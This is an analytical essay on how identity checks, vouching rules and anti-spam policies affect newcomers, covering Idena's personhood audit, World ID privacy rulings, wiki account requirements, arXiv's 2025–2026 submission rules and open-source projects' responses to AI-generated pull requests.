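Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, put into practice the simultaneous test that Douceur described, in which everybody must attend at once. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman audited its first three years in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*.

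An applicant first needed an invitation, so Idena also involved a form of vouching. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at a fixed time and solved six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed photographs in two orders, only one of which told a story. An applicant became "verified" after two sessions and reached full "human" status after four. Members who kept missing sessions gradually lost their status.

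Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots failed to get past the checks and create fake accounts in the period ending in May 2022. They roughly estimated that one very quick person could run two accounts at once, or in very rare cases three.

But the ceremony was hard for many honest people to attend. During the audit it started at 13:30 UTC, which is 10:30 p.m. in Japan and 5:30 a.m. in California in winter. Nurses on shift, parents of small children and people with unreliable connections would have missed some sessions. Blind people could not have solved puzzles made of photographs.

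### Verified people, hidden operators

Idena paid members in its own tokens for attending its identity checks, worth between $2 and $14 for about 30 minutes every one to three weeks. Its designers hoped each person would have one account, one vote and one reward. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

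Idena had tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking a fifth of each account's earnings. Withdrawing this money cancelled the account's human status. A buyer therefore could not trust a seller, who could take the locked money after the sale and leave the buyer with a worthless account. Accounts also needed a person to solve puzzles every few weeks.

This made an outright sale unattractive but left room for an ongoing arrangement. An operator recruited people, had them attend each ceremony, and held the secret keys to their accounts, which gave the operator control of any rewards and votes. At best, the operator paid the members for proving that they were human. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. A few pools of accounts were cooperative, but operators controlled most pools.

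Idena's public records listed all of these people as verified members. Anyone measuring access by enrollment would have concluded that the system included them, although someone else made the decisions and might keep much of the money. Some may have been content with a few dollars for half an hour's work. But the less a person understood about what the keys controlled, the easier it was for the operator to take the larger share.

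Venues could face the same problem. Suppose a spammer rents a student's credential to open an account on a preprint server and gets it banned. The student, who has never visited the site, can no longer join under that credential. The server's operators cannot tell that this has happened, because the credential hides who he is.

Such deals are more tempting when an account is worth more. If a spammer expects to earn 10 cents per submission and the venue allows two a month, the credential brings in 20 cents a month, much less than Idena's members received. If the venue allows 1,000, the credential brings in $100 a month, and renting it becomes attractive. A per-person cap therefore reduces demand for rented credentials as well as spam. Adler and colleagues similarly warn that, without limits, "authentication farms" could let people verify accounts and hand them to bots.

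The audit covered only one network, which paid its members, so it cannot show how common puppeteering would be in a system without payments. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, but they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. The audit's best lesson is that payments can attract people who need a few dollars and have little idea what they are giving up. The same concern was behind the rulings on World in Kenya, Colombia and the Philippines. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the Spanish agency that it would test replacing token rewards in Spain with benefits such as digital subscriptions. That may reduce the pressure on people, depending on how easily they can resell the benefits.

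World also has a selfie check that compares a live photograph with the Orb's image stored on the person's phone. This makes a stolen credential harder to use, but a person under an operator's direction can take a selfie on request.

### Privacy at enrolment and at use

Defenders of credentials say the cryptography resolves the privacy objection, because sites learn only that a valid person is present. The company behind World also points to its open-source code, images that stay on the user's phone, and a method that splits the processing of iris data between several parties. It says this method makes the data anonymous once they leave the Orb.

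The regulators' objections mostly concern enrolment. To refuse anyone a second credential, the system has to recognise people who have already enrolled, so it must keep a code derived from each person's eyes. AEPD argued that this code appears to be biometric data because its purpose is to establish that a person is unique. Colombia's regulator likewise held that encrypting or splitting the data does not make them anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

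The problem seems to be that proving nobody can follow a person from site to site does not establish what information the issuer holds.

 Even so, the Spanish warning is preventive and does not find that World broke the law.

AEPD also said that when the company tells people they hold their data on "your device", it seems to mean the company's own app, so users may not fully control the data. The agency expects the company to consider less intrusive methods that would work equally well, including ones without biometrics. It considers identification, which picks one person out of many, harder to justify than a well-designed local check, such as one that compares a face with an image on the same phone. But a local check cannot show that somebody has enrolled only once, so a system that promises one credential per person cannot simply switch to it.

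### Speaking under a pseudonym

People who write under a pseudonym, such as dissidents or employees reporting misconduct, may stay silent if they merely believe a credential could expose them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and others. Readers may discount posts from people without credentials, and a hostile government may withhold credentials from its critics. Websites can also still track people through their browsers, even if the credential hides their identity.

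They reply that credentials reveal much less than a real-name rule would, and that a verified pseudonym might help an honest but unknown writer be believed. This argument is strongest for venues that would otherwise require a passport, and weak for venues that currently require nothing.

A credential may also come to prove more than it did at first. World's Zoom check compares the video feed with a selfie and the Orb's image, then shows a "Human" badge to everyone on the call. This is a sensible defence against impostors, but others on the call will see that an employee who refuses the scan has no badge.

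### Several issuers

Adler and colleagues propose several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. People could then choose which issuers to trust, and no single issuer could exclude them. However, having several issuers loosens the limit on spam. If a venue accepts four issuers and allows two papers a month per credential, one person with all four credentials could submit eight papers a month.

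The gain in access from accepting several issuers depends on whether the same people fail at each one. Suppose each of four issuers wrongly turns away 20% of people. If the failures are independent, 0.16% of people fail all four (0.2⁴), but if the same people fail each time, 20% do. The World Bank's finding on SIM cards suggests considerable overlap, since people without an ID often cannot get a phone number either.

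Venues also decide which issuers to accept, and each additional one means more work and another organisation that might issue fraudulent credentials. If a forum accepts only World ID, a newcomer in Colombia has no choice of issuer, even if many others exist.

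## Natural experiments on account rules and vouching

Few venues would agree to impose an entry check on a random half of their visitors, but many change their rules for everyone at once. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment and compare contributions in the weeks before and after it. This method can detect deterrence, because contributions drop when people see the new rule and leave, but it rarely shows who left.

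### Wikis that began requiring accounts

Requiring a username and password is about the mildest check a venue can impose, because visitors don't have to say who they are. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, measured what wikis, websites whose readers can edit the pages, lose by imposing this check. All the wikis were hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), a company whose sites cover subjects such as video games and television series. Most Wikia sites let people edit without an account. In September 2012 the company's staff gave the researchers a list of 181 wikis that had stopped allowing this, and 136 of them were active enough for a comparison.

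Each wiki's administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, but ordinary editors apparently had no warning. Hill and Shaw searched a random tenth of the wikis for an announcement and found none. An announcement could have led people to rush in their last edits before the rule took effect.

The study covers eight weeks on either side of each change. An edit counts as bad if another user later reverted it, restoring the page to exactly its earlier state. For each wiki, the researchers fitted a curve to the weekly counts to allow for existing growth or decline, then estimated the jump in the week the rule began.

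| Weekly figure for a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts that made an edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that stood | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The rule kept out most of the damage, as the administrators had hoped. It also removed 208 edits that would have stood and only 34 that others would have reverted, or about six good edits for every bad one. (Hill and Shaw put the price at seven, apparently by dividing all 242 lost edits by the 34 bad ones.)

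A "good" edit, one that stood, may have only added a comma, or it may be vandalism that nobody noticed. The lasting-words measure deals with this by counting each word again for every later version of the page that still contains it, up to seven versions. It fell even more than the number of edits did, so the wikis were losing substantial writing as well as small corrections.

The rise in new accounts is much less certain. The estimate was positive for only 60 wikis and negative for 73, and the rise is no longer statistically significant when the largest tenth of wikis are excluded. So there is little evidence that the rule turned passing visitors into members.

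People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer edits that were not reverted, by the study's estimates, although they faced no new requirement. Hill and Shaw think that strangers' edits give members something to correct and build on. Some administrators may also have introduced the rule just as interest in a game or series was fading, in which case activity would have fallen anyway. The curves only partly account for this possibility.

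The effect varied a lot. The number of edits that stood fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50, and Hill and Shaw do not claim that the result would hold for wikis that never made the change. They cite two similar findings. Volunteers on a citizen-science site classified over 60% more items when they did not need accounts, and in an unpublished study by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asking people to register cut overall productivity by 25–30%.

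### How much spam would justify an account rule

People without accounts cause as much as 97% of the vandalism on Wikipedia, according to Hill and Shaw. That figure supports requiring accounts, but it doesn't count the useful edits that people without accounts make. On the typical wiki, only about 7% of edits were bad before it began requiring accounts.

If losing a good edit is exactly as harmful as admitting a bad one, and the rule always stops 77% of bad edits and 34% of good ones, it breaks even when the wiki receives about 270 bad edits a week instead of 44, roughly six times as many. Bad edits would then make up 30% of all edits. Maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey estimated that about a quarter of pull requests are low quality or AI-generated, a little below that share.

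Weighting good and bad submissions equally probably overstates the rule's value on a wiki, where undoing damage usually takes less work than writing something useful, but it understates the rule's value at a project like curl, where a single invented security report took hours to check. If one bad submission does as much harm as the loss of three good ones, the break-even share falls from 30% to 13%.

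The wikis made their changes in 2012 or earlier, long before language models could produce spam. A casual vandal may not bother to register, but software can open accounts all day. Hill and Shaw's 77% is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of machine-made spam that an account rule would stop today. If the rule stopped only 40%, the break-even share at equal weights would rise to 46%. The 34% loss of good edits that they found is more likely to hold, because registering takes honest visitors the same effort as before. But that figure applies to edits that people make in a spare minute, and the loss would probably be smaller among people submitting a paper they had worked on for a year.

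### Six changes at arXiv

arXiv asks newcomers for much more than a password. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it changed its rules at least six times, always partly to spare its moderators.

| Date | Change | Newcomer it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere | A student with an unpublished survey |
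| December 2025 | In mathematics, an institutional email address alone no longer replaces an endorser | A student who knows no arXiv author |
| January 2026 | The same rule covers all fields | The same student in any other field |
| February 2026 | Every paper needs a full English version | An author who cannot check the translation |
| May 2026 | arXiv announces a one-year ban for unchecked AI output | A co-author who did not check the references |
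| October 2026 | Each author may submit two papers a month and have three active at once | Hardly anyone with a single paper |

arXiv already required some authors to have an endorser before January. A first-time author could usually submit without one by using an email address from a reputable university or research institution (Library Learning Space, 2026), but an independent researcher without such an address needed an endorser. The change newly affected mostly students and staff at institutions, who might be expected to find an endorser more easily.

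Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, had argued for the change in comments to Data & Society in October 2025, saying that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from long-time authors who had become less careful. His son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a complete paper with figures and references, and suggested registering at arXiv with an institutional email address. Alumni and hospital accounts had already made such addresses a poor sign of expertise, and now chatbots were recommending them to people with no training in the field.

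Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, was blunter, telling Jones (2026), a reporter for *Science*, that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. By this account, the rule is meant to deter some newcomers. But it applies equally to a very junior student whose first paper is sound.

### Finding someone to vouch

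arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page describes two ways in. Authors with an institutional address may get automatic endorsement if a co-author has already submitted a joint paper and they have claimed it as theirs. Everyone else has to find an endorser, preferably somebody they know personally, such as a thesis adviser.

A newcomer without such a contact starts a submission and receives an email containing an endorsement request. They look up recent arXiv papers related to their own, click a link that shows which authors may endorse, and write to them. arXiv warns against emailing many potential endorsers at once or the same one repeatedly, which protects busy scientists but also limits how often a newcomer can try.

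arXiv does not expect endorsers to check that a paper is correct. They should know the author or see the paper, and judge whether it suits the field. Even so, strangers may find few takers. At least one astronomer publicly refuses every request because he has no time to sort through them.

Monperrus, who receives more endorsement requests because of generative AI, asks for a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification, then a complete draft, which he puts through an automated AI review. His rules are public, and he wants to help genuine researchers who lack an endorser. But newcomers who turn to him must pass both checks to satisfy a vouching rule. A student without a passport could get stuck even with a good paper, depending on which documents the verification accepts.

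In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher published an exchange with arXiv's support staff. The researcher argued that endorsement puts some people at a structural disadvantage, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. Staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that they kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what the site shows. According to the letter, staff closed the ticket without answering the researcher's proposal for a provisional route in which arXiv would review the submission itself.

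In the letter, the researcher argues that arXiv breached Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the US law on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. This is the researcher's own reading of the law, and the letter gives one side of a single dispute. The exchange took place from 11 to 16 January 2026, days before the rule for all fields began, so the complaint concerns the older system. The letter is still a rare record of a refusal. arXiv generally tells people who fail to find an endorser that they may post the work on their own websites or send it to a journal.

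### English versions and peer review first

arXiv used to accept papers in any language if they had an English abstract. Its moderators could not judge papers they could not read, Wijers told Physics Today (2026), and English versions would reach more people. About 300 volunteers do the moderating. When Wijers was one of them, he spent about 30 seconds on a paper and no more than half an hour a day. The growth in submissions and the arrival of free translation software settled the matter.

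Only about 1% of arXiv submissions were in languages other than English, or roughly 240 a month at the volume Physics Today gives. The announcement still drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, many from French mathematicians, and the administrators called that a record. Some commenters said they might stop using arXiv, and others offered to moderate in their own languages. Idrissi, a member of the mathematics community, calls the rule a soft ban on publishing in other languages and objects to how casually arXiv treats the quality of translations.

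arXiv does accept machine translation if it is faithful to the original, Slator reports. That makes the rule cheap to follow, and Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects it to bring in more foreign-language papers, because moderators will be able to read them. The cost falls on authors whose English is too weak to check the result. They are responsible for whatever the software writes, including under the rule on unchecked AI output that arXiv announced three months later.

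*Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement, says that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will post them. According to The Decoder, these papers used to be rare and good, but AI now makes them easy to produce. arXiv says it never officially accepted them and that moderators had let them through only at their discretion. The rule exempts ordinary research papers. arXiv may extend it to other fields.

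A newcomer with a position paper now has to get it accepted at another venue before posting it on arXiv. If NeurIPS wrongly rejects the paper because of a detector's score, the author can't post it until a different venue accepts it, which can take many months.

### A ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media reported that his examples were invented references and remarks the model had left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, the authors would have to get their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

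A citation to a nonexistent paper is much better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can look for the paper and the accused author can produce it if it exists. arXiv's ban should therefore wrong few careful writers, even those whose style detectors tend to flag. Times Higher Education reported that research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

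The main risk is to co-authors. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv typically holds everyone who agreed to be listed as an author jointly responsible for a paper. A student whose senior colleague pastes in an invented reference could be barred from submitting for a year along with the colleague. If an offending paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible, which protects members of very large teams but not of small ones.

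Reinstatement is also harder for newcomers. Sigurðsson, who describes the process more mildly than Dietterich did, says that suspended authors can ask to be reinstated, that some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that after three such papers there is usually no further restriction. A busy laboratory may publish three papers in a few months, but somebody at the start of a career may need years.

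### The submission cap

Boboris calls the October cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what authors with AI tools can reasonably be expected to produce. Before these tools, people could write only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded the practical limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has now tied the flow of science to the time its volunteers can spare, and that rejected submissions count towards the cap. Counting rejections could matter to newcomers, who have one more try that month if their first submission fails over the format or the choice of section.

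According to Times Higher Education, submissions still rose by about 4% in the first month of the cap, though they might have risen more without it. A per-person cap cannot do much about growth that comes from more people submitting.

### First-time submitters after the vouching rule

*The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) uses the vouching rule as a natural experiment. Wang used arXiv's records of three million papers to count first-time submitters in each of 143 subject subcategories for each week from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. The main model estimates newcomers relative to all submissions, with a separate baseline for each subcategory and each calendar month.

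Newcomer entry fell by an estimated 13.3% after the rule, with an error margin of about 2% to 23%. Other versions of the model gave estimates from 10.9% to 17.8%. The weekly figures were flat before the rule, dropped as soon as it began and stayed lower. That pattern is hard to explain without the rule, although the size of the drop is uncertain.

Results differed widely by field. In the table, the ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors, and the density of ties is the average number of different co-authors per author.

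| Field | Density of ties | Change in newcomer entry | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | 14.1 | −48.9% | −71% to −11% |
| Economics | 2.8 | −48.7% | −71% to −10% |
| Computer science | 13.9 | −21.4% | −29% to −13% |
| Statistics | 3.8 | −11.5% | −34% to +18% |
| Mathematics | 2.4 | −6.2% | −24% to +15% |
| Physics | 89.6 | −6.1% | −16% to +5% |
| Electrical engineering | 8.6 | −5.1% | −29% to +27% |

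Only computer science has a narrow range. The headline figures for quantitative biology and economics are falls of nearly half, but their ranges also include a fall of a tenth.

The field estimates rest on very few weeks because the model gives each month its own normal level. Outside mathematics, all of a field's subcategories changed their rule on the same day, 21 January, so only January has weeks from both before and after the change. From February on, the month's level absorbs any effect of the change. Economics has three subcategories, so its estimate depends on perhaps half a dozen weekly counts at the end of January, compared with the first weeks of the year, which include the holidays.

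The evidence is firmer for quantitative biology, where the raw number of first-time uploaders fell from 3.3 a day before the rule to 1.5 a day after it.

Another problem with measuring newcomers as a share of total submissions is that the share can fall even if no newcomers leave. Suppose newcomers submit 21 of every 100 papers, about their average share in Wang's data. If established authors use AI to write more and the total rises to 115 while newcomers still submit 21, the newcomers' share falls to about 18%, a 13% drop. Submissions were growing quickly in early 2026, so this may explain some of the measured fall. It can't explain the sudden drop in the first week, because established authors did not all start submitting more on 21 January.

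### Do sparse fields suffer more?

Wang attributes the differences to newcomers finding an endorser more easily in fields where people have many co-authors. The idea is plausible, but the study's figures support it poorly.

Across the seven fields, the rank correlation between the density of ties and the size of the fall is exactly zero. Mathematics has the sparsest ties and barely fell, while quantitative biology has the second-densest and fell the most. Wang describes mathematics as a core arXiv field, which may well be why it barely fell, but that is a different explanation from the density of ties.

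A separate model of all 143 subcategories does show the pattern, though it is small. Subcategories in the same discipline tend to move together, so they are not fully independent evidence. If the calculation allows for this by grouping them into arXiv's eight endorsement areas, a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.098). If it groups by subcategory instead, the figure is one in 200 (p = 0.005). Wang prefers grouping by subcategory because density varies at that level, but grouping by area seems safer because arXiv sets the rule by area.

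Even taking the estimates at face value, density explains little of the difference between fields. Given the field averages, the model predicts a fall of about 16% in mathematics and economics and 9% in physics. That seven-point gap is much smaller than the 43-point gap between economics and physics in the table. Physics may also have been affected. When Wang compares the days just before and after 21 January, physics drops by 18.6%, nearly as much as computer science.

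A simpler explanation is where a newcomer's teachers publish. An endorser needs recent arXiv papers in the same area. Most supervisors in mathematics and physics have them, but many economists and biologists post their preprints elsewhere, so a student's professor may not qualify. Wang hints at this when describing biologists as outsiders on a site that physicists and mathematicians dominate. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though arXiv could easily count the eligible endorsers in each field.

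### Spammers or scholars

Hill and Shaw could tell good edits from bad ones because wiki members revert bad edits. Wang has no such measure, so a newcomer who disappears from the data may be a student without contacts or someone with a chatbot-generated theory of the universe.

arXiv's public records contain only the papers it has posted, not those its moderators refused. As a rough bound, if the rule shut out no honest newcomers, at least 13% of newcomers' posted papers must have been spam that the moderators had let through. That is easy to believe, since moderators have half a minute per paper. In quantitative biology and economics, about half would have to have been spam, which is much harder to believe, although the true falls in newcomers' papers there may be far smaller than half.

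Some of the missing newcomers probably lost nothing, because Wang counts the people who upload papers, not everyone who writes them. A doctoral student who cannot upload a joint paper can ask an endorsed co-author to do it. The student is still named on the paper and can later claim it, and may then qualify for automatic endorsement. Until then, Wang's data include the student among the missing. People who write alone cannot use this workaround, so the same statistical fall can be a mild nuisance in a field of large teams and a real barrier in a field of single authors.

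Tracking whether newcomers' papers later appear in journals would help show whom the rule kept out. If it mainly removed spam, the share of papers that reach journals should be higher for newcomers admitted under the rule than for newcomers a year earlier. If it mainly removed unconnected scholars, that share should hardly change.

### Whether biologists moved elsewhere

Wang suggests that excluded biologists went to bioRxiv, a biology preprint server that does not require endorsement. Average daily submissions there rose by about 24, from 178.2 before 21 January to 202.1 after it. arXiv's quantitative biology section lost about two newcomers a day, so even if all of them had moved to bioRxiv, they would account for less than a tenth of the rise.

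The comparison is still useful because it rules out a general slump in biology preprints as the cause of arXiv's fall. It can't show that anybody moved, which would require matching author names across the two servers. Wang proposes this as future work. Economists and computer scientists may have had other places to go, but the study does not cover them.

### What the rule did for arXiv's workload

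If newcomers supply about a fifth of arXiv's papers and the rule cut their number by 13%, it reduced the total by roughly 3%. Monthly submissions meanwhile rose from an average of about 24,000, as Physics Today reported in January, to more than 40,000 in September. Keeping out every newcomer would not have offset that growth.

The moderators may have gained more than 3%, because the records leave out refused submissions and, if Ginsparg is right, newcomers sent in many of them. arXiv could settle this by publishing how many first-time submissions it refused each month before and after January. The same figures would show how much spam the rule stopped for each newcomer arXiv lost. Hill and Shaw could make that comparison for wikis, but nobody outside arXiv can yet make it for preprints. Some software projects have since adopted vouching for code contributors without having that comparison.

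## Records and surveys from open-source software projects

arXiv's public records show only the papers it accepts, but most open-source projects also leave their refusals online. Anyone can look up a rejected proposal on GitHub and see its date, its author and whatever the maintainers wrote about it. Software is therefore the easiest field in which to count refusals, though the records rarely show whether the author was honest.

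### How people enter a project

An outsider who wants to change a project's code edits a personal copy, then opens a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the changes (add them to the official version). Automated tests usually run first. A maintainer then reads the changes, may ask for corrections, and either merges the request or closes it.

Many long-term contributors start as users of the software, then send small fixes and eventually join the core team. To help newcomers begin, many projects label some easy tasks "good first issue" (an issue is a recorded bug or request).

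Reviewing a newcomer's first pull request often takes a maintainer more time than the code is worth. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) describe how the team behind the Zig programming language justifies that time. The team treats the review as an investment in a person who may become a trusted contributor. It bans AI-written contributions because reviewing them does nothing to develop such a person.

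### One-time contributors in 294 projects

In July 2026, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* reported on 294 popular and active GitHub projects. The researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding accounts marked as bots. They had no unaffected projects for comparison, so they fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and extended it through 2025 to estimate what would have happened if AI coding tools had not become routine that year. The table shows how far the real figures for 2025 differed from this projection, known as the counterfactual.

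| Contributors | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.80% (about 520 more) | −1.06% |
| People with more than one contribution | +6.91% (about 497 more) | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% (about 25 more) | −18.18% |

A one-time contributor is someone who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a project. The percentages are relative, so the 18.18% fall means maintainers merged roughly 40% of these people's requests instead of the expected 50%.

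By the study's figures, one-time contributors sent only about one in eighteen of the extra requests, so blocking them all would hardly have reduced the maintainers' work. The rest came from people with more than one contribution, probably including some spammers who sent several requests to the same project. A rule against strangers might have stopped those spammers at their first attempt.

The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The merged share fell less for all contributors together than for either group separately, which is impossible if the mix of contributors barely changed. The researchers fitted a separate model for each row, and their estimates seem to be inconsistent by about two percentage points. That discrepancy is small next to the ten-point fall for one-time contributors, but large enough to cast doubt on the other two rows.

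The study also had no data on who used AI, and the researchers do not rule out other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. They repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024 and found no significant effect on pull requests. This is reassuring, but they ran the check only on the totals, not on one-time contributors.

### Worse submissions or harsher treatment

A fall in the share of requests merged cannot show whether newcomers sent worse code or maintainers treated them more harshly. Suppose that in a normal year 100 one-time contributors send a request each and maintainers merge 50. The next year 106 requests arrive and maintainers merge 43, which matches the study's estimates. These counts could arise because only 43 requests were good enough and maintainers judged them as before, or because 50 were good enough and tired maintainers closed seven of those because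 they came from strangers.

Extra worthless requests would explain only about a third of the 18% relative fall in the merge rate. If all six extra requests were worthless and nothing else had changed, maintainers would have merged 50 of 106, or 47%, a relative fall of less than 6%. Some people who used to write their own code may now send unchecked AI output, or good newcomers may have stayed away. Reviewers may also have become stricter.

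Part of the fall may be harmless. A newcomer whose first request is merged and who then sends another no longer counts as a one-time contributor. If AI tools make a second request easier, more successful newcomers leave the group, and the merged share among the rest falls even though nobody is treated worse.

Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, avoid this last problem by counting everyone's first request to a project, whether or not they came back. In 37 of the most popular GitHub projects, maintainers merged 61.9% of first requests that addressed a "good first issue" in the year to June 2023, 48.5% the next year and 42.2% the year after. Much of the fall therefore came before 2025, the assumed start of the change in the larger study.

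Maintainers merged 83.5% of newcomers' bug fixes in the year to June 2023 and 45.9% two years later, while the share for new features stayed at around 54%. General hostility to newcomers should have lowered both rates, although the last year's rate for features is based on only 35 pull requests. Merged and unmerged pull requests did not differ in size or description length, so these measures can't show whether quality fell.

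Maintainers also offered fewer easy tasks. The share of issues labelled as suitable for beginners fell from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards, although newcomers kept responding to about 27% of them. Maintainers of the video-downloading tool yt-dlp labelled far fewer after they introduced protections against spam in August 2024. Maintainers of the game engine Godot labelled none for 17 months, during which they revised their contribution rules to reduce spam. Hoshikawa and colleagues call the link to AI anecdotal, and most of the projects showed no clear trend. But when maintainers don't post easy tasks, newcomers lose a way to start contributing, and records of refusals would not include that loss.

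### Requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose studied pull requests that maintainers had rejected as AI slop. Maintainers often rename or label such requests, so the researchers searched pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular projects for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". They found 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed at about 330 in June and July. Two projects, the Python tool click and Hugging Face's Transformers library, accounted for 42% of the total.

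These numbers are a lower bound because many maintainers close bad requests without using any of the search terms. They probably also reflect the spread of the word "slop".

Maintainers merged only 11 of the flagged pull requests. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. The typical request received one comment and changed two files. The typical pull request in a study from before AI coding tools also changed two files, so size alone would not have distinguished the flagged ones.

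The three researchers then read the discussions and sorted the stated reasons. The table shows the most common ones and a few others. A request could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots | Could the author answer it with evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | – | No |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – | Sometimes |
| The changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – | Sometimes |
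| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 54 | Hardly |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 | Usually |
| The author's profile | 82 | 12 | Hardly |
| Too little testing | 67 | 10 | Yes |
| The code failed to build | 42 | – | Yes |
| Explicit trace of an AI tool | 7 | – | Sometimes |

Raskin and colleagues count 439 requests closed or marked without a reason, about a quarter of the 1,779 still available to read, though they describe these as the majority. The two largest projects account for 339 of the 439. In the other projects, "looks AI to me" was about as common as no reason.

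"Looks AI to me" means that the maintainer or bot gave no reason beyond the impression that AI had produced the request. Some of these impressions were surely right, but an honest author can do little about a wrong one. The 7,000 writers in the earlier example had the same difficulty with a detector, except that here nobody has measured how often the impressions are wrong.

Judging authors by their profiles is a more direct problem for newcomers. One bot on the Transformers project flagged people who had a new GitHub account or had copied unusually many projects within 24 hours. Both are typical of spammers, but every honest newcomer to GitHub also has a new account.

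Some bots told contributors how to get a closed submission reconsidered, while some maintainers closed submissions without explanation. On one project, a bot told contributors to attach a screenshot or video if they were human and had tested the change. Another bot invited people to resubmit if they believed the closure was a mistake.

### Whether anyone could count the wrong flags

Nobody measured how many flags were wrong. The study reports 173 "false positives", but these are search errors, such as matches where "slop" had an unrelated meaning or a bot had opened the request, not cases where maintainers wrongly accused someone.

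Measuring wrong accusations would require knowing how each author worked, which the public record seldom shows. Only 13.9% of the requests disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The other 84.5% may include requests from people who hid their AI use and from people who didn't use AI. Raskin and colleagues also acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken an inexperienced person's weak code for AI output.

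Authors protested against only 4.1% of the closures or flags, about 73 requests. The researchers take this as some reassurance that the flags were right, but it is weak evidence because a beginner whose first request is labeled "slop" within hours may be too embarrassed to argue or may leave. The 4.1% also includes people who lashed out at the maintainers or asked for their request to be reopened, so it is not a count of honest authors.

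### Written rules for newcomers

Projects have recently begun to write down their rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 such policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects. About 83% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 15% forbid it. Most of the policies that allow it require the contributor to understand, review or test the work.

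Robles and German read the policies of 209 projects and found that 17 (8%) explicitly distinguish new from regular contributors. The table shows how they do so, and some projects use more than one way.

| Practice | Projects | Examples | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers may exempt trusted members from the AI rules | 5 | Ghostty, Polars | Faces rules that insiders do not |
| Code must address work the project has already accepted or discussed | 6 | ESLint, go-delve | Has to get agreement before coding |
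| Easy tasks reserved for newcomers | 6 | LLVM, Firefox | Has less competition for a first task |
| Stricter rules in mentoring programmes | 3 | CPython, CCExtractor | Gets less help from AI while learning |
| Different expectations in practice, not in the rules | 4 | Linux kernel, curl | Cannot read the real rule anywhere |

Tasks reserved for newcomers help some of them more than others. LLVM, a collection of tools for building programming languages, forbids using AI on its "good first issues" because these are meant for learning. The rule stops people with chatbots from finishing these tasks before a student who wants to learn can try them, but it also shuts out beginners who need AI's help to understand the code.

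Hora and colleagues counted the countermeasures against slop in the policies. Closing requests with little or no review appeared 91 times and banning users 39 times, while only nine policies restrict new or external contributors. Six require approval before a request, and three have stopped accepting requests. The type checker Mypy closes pull requests from new contributors if AI mostly generated them with little human input. PocketBase, which makes software for storing an app's data, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam.

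Rules against AI-generated contributions can be hardest on newcomers, even when they apply to everyone. The project behind Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, says it will reject pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. Maintainers will probably suspect a stranger more readily than a colleague whose style they know. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, adds people who submit bad AI work to a public list that blocks their future contributions, and it invites other projects to consult the list. A newcomer listed by mistake could also be shut out of projects they have never visited.

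Restrictions on AI-written messages may also exclude honest people. Among the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI in comments and discussions, 13.9% permit it, and the rest have no rule on it. NumPy and several other scientific Python projects accept code written with AI if the author discloses it, but not AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that tests can expose bad code, while a report of an invented bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it. That is a good reason, but it means a programmer with weak English can use AI to write code but not to explain it. The data platform Directus allows AI to draft, refine or translate messages, and Robles and German argue that policies should not exclude people who need AI to take part.

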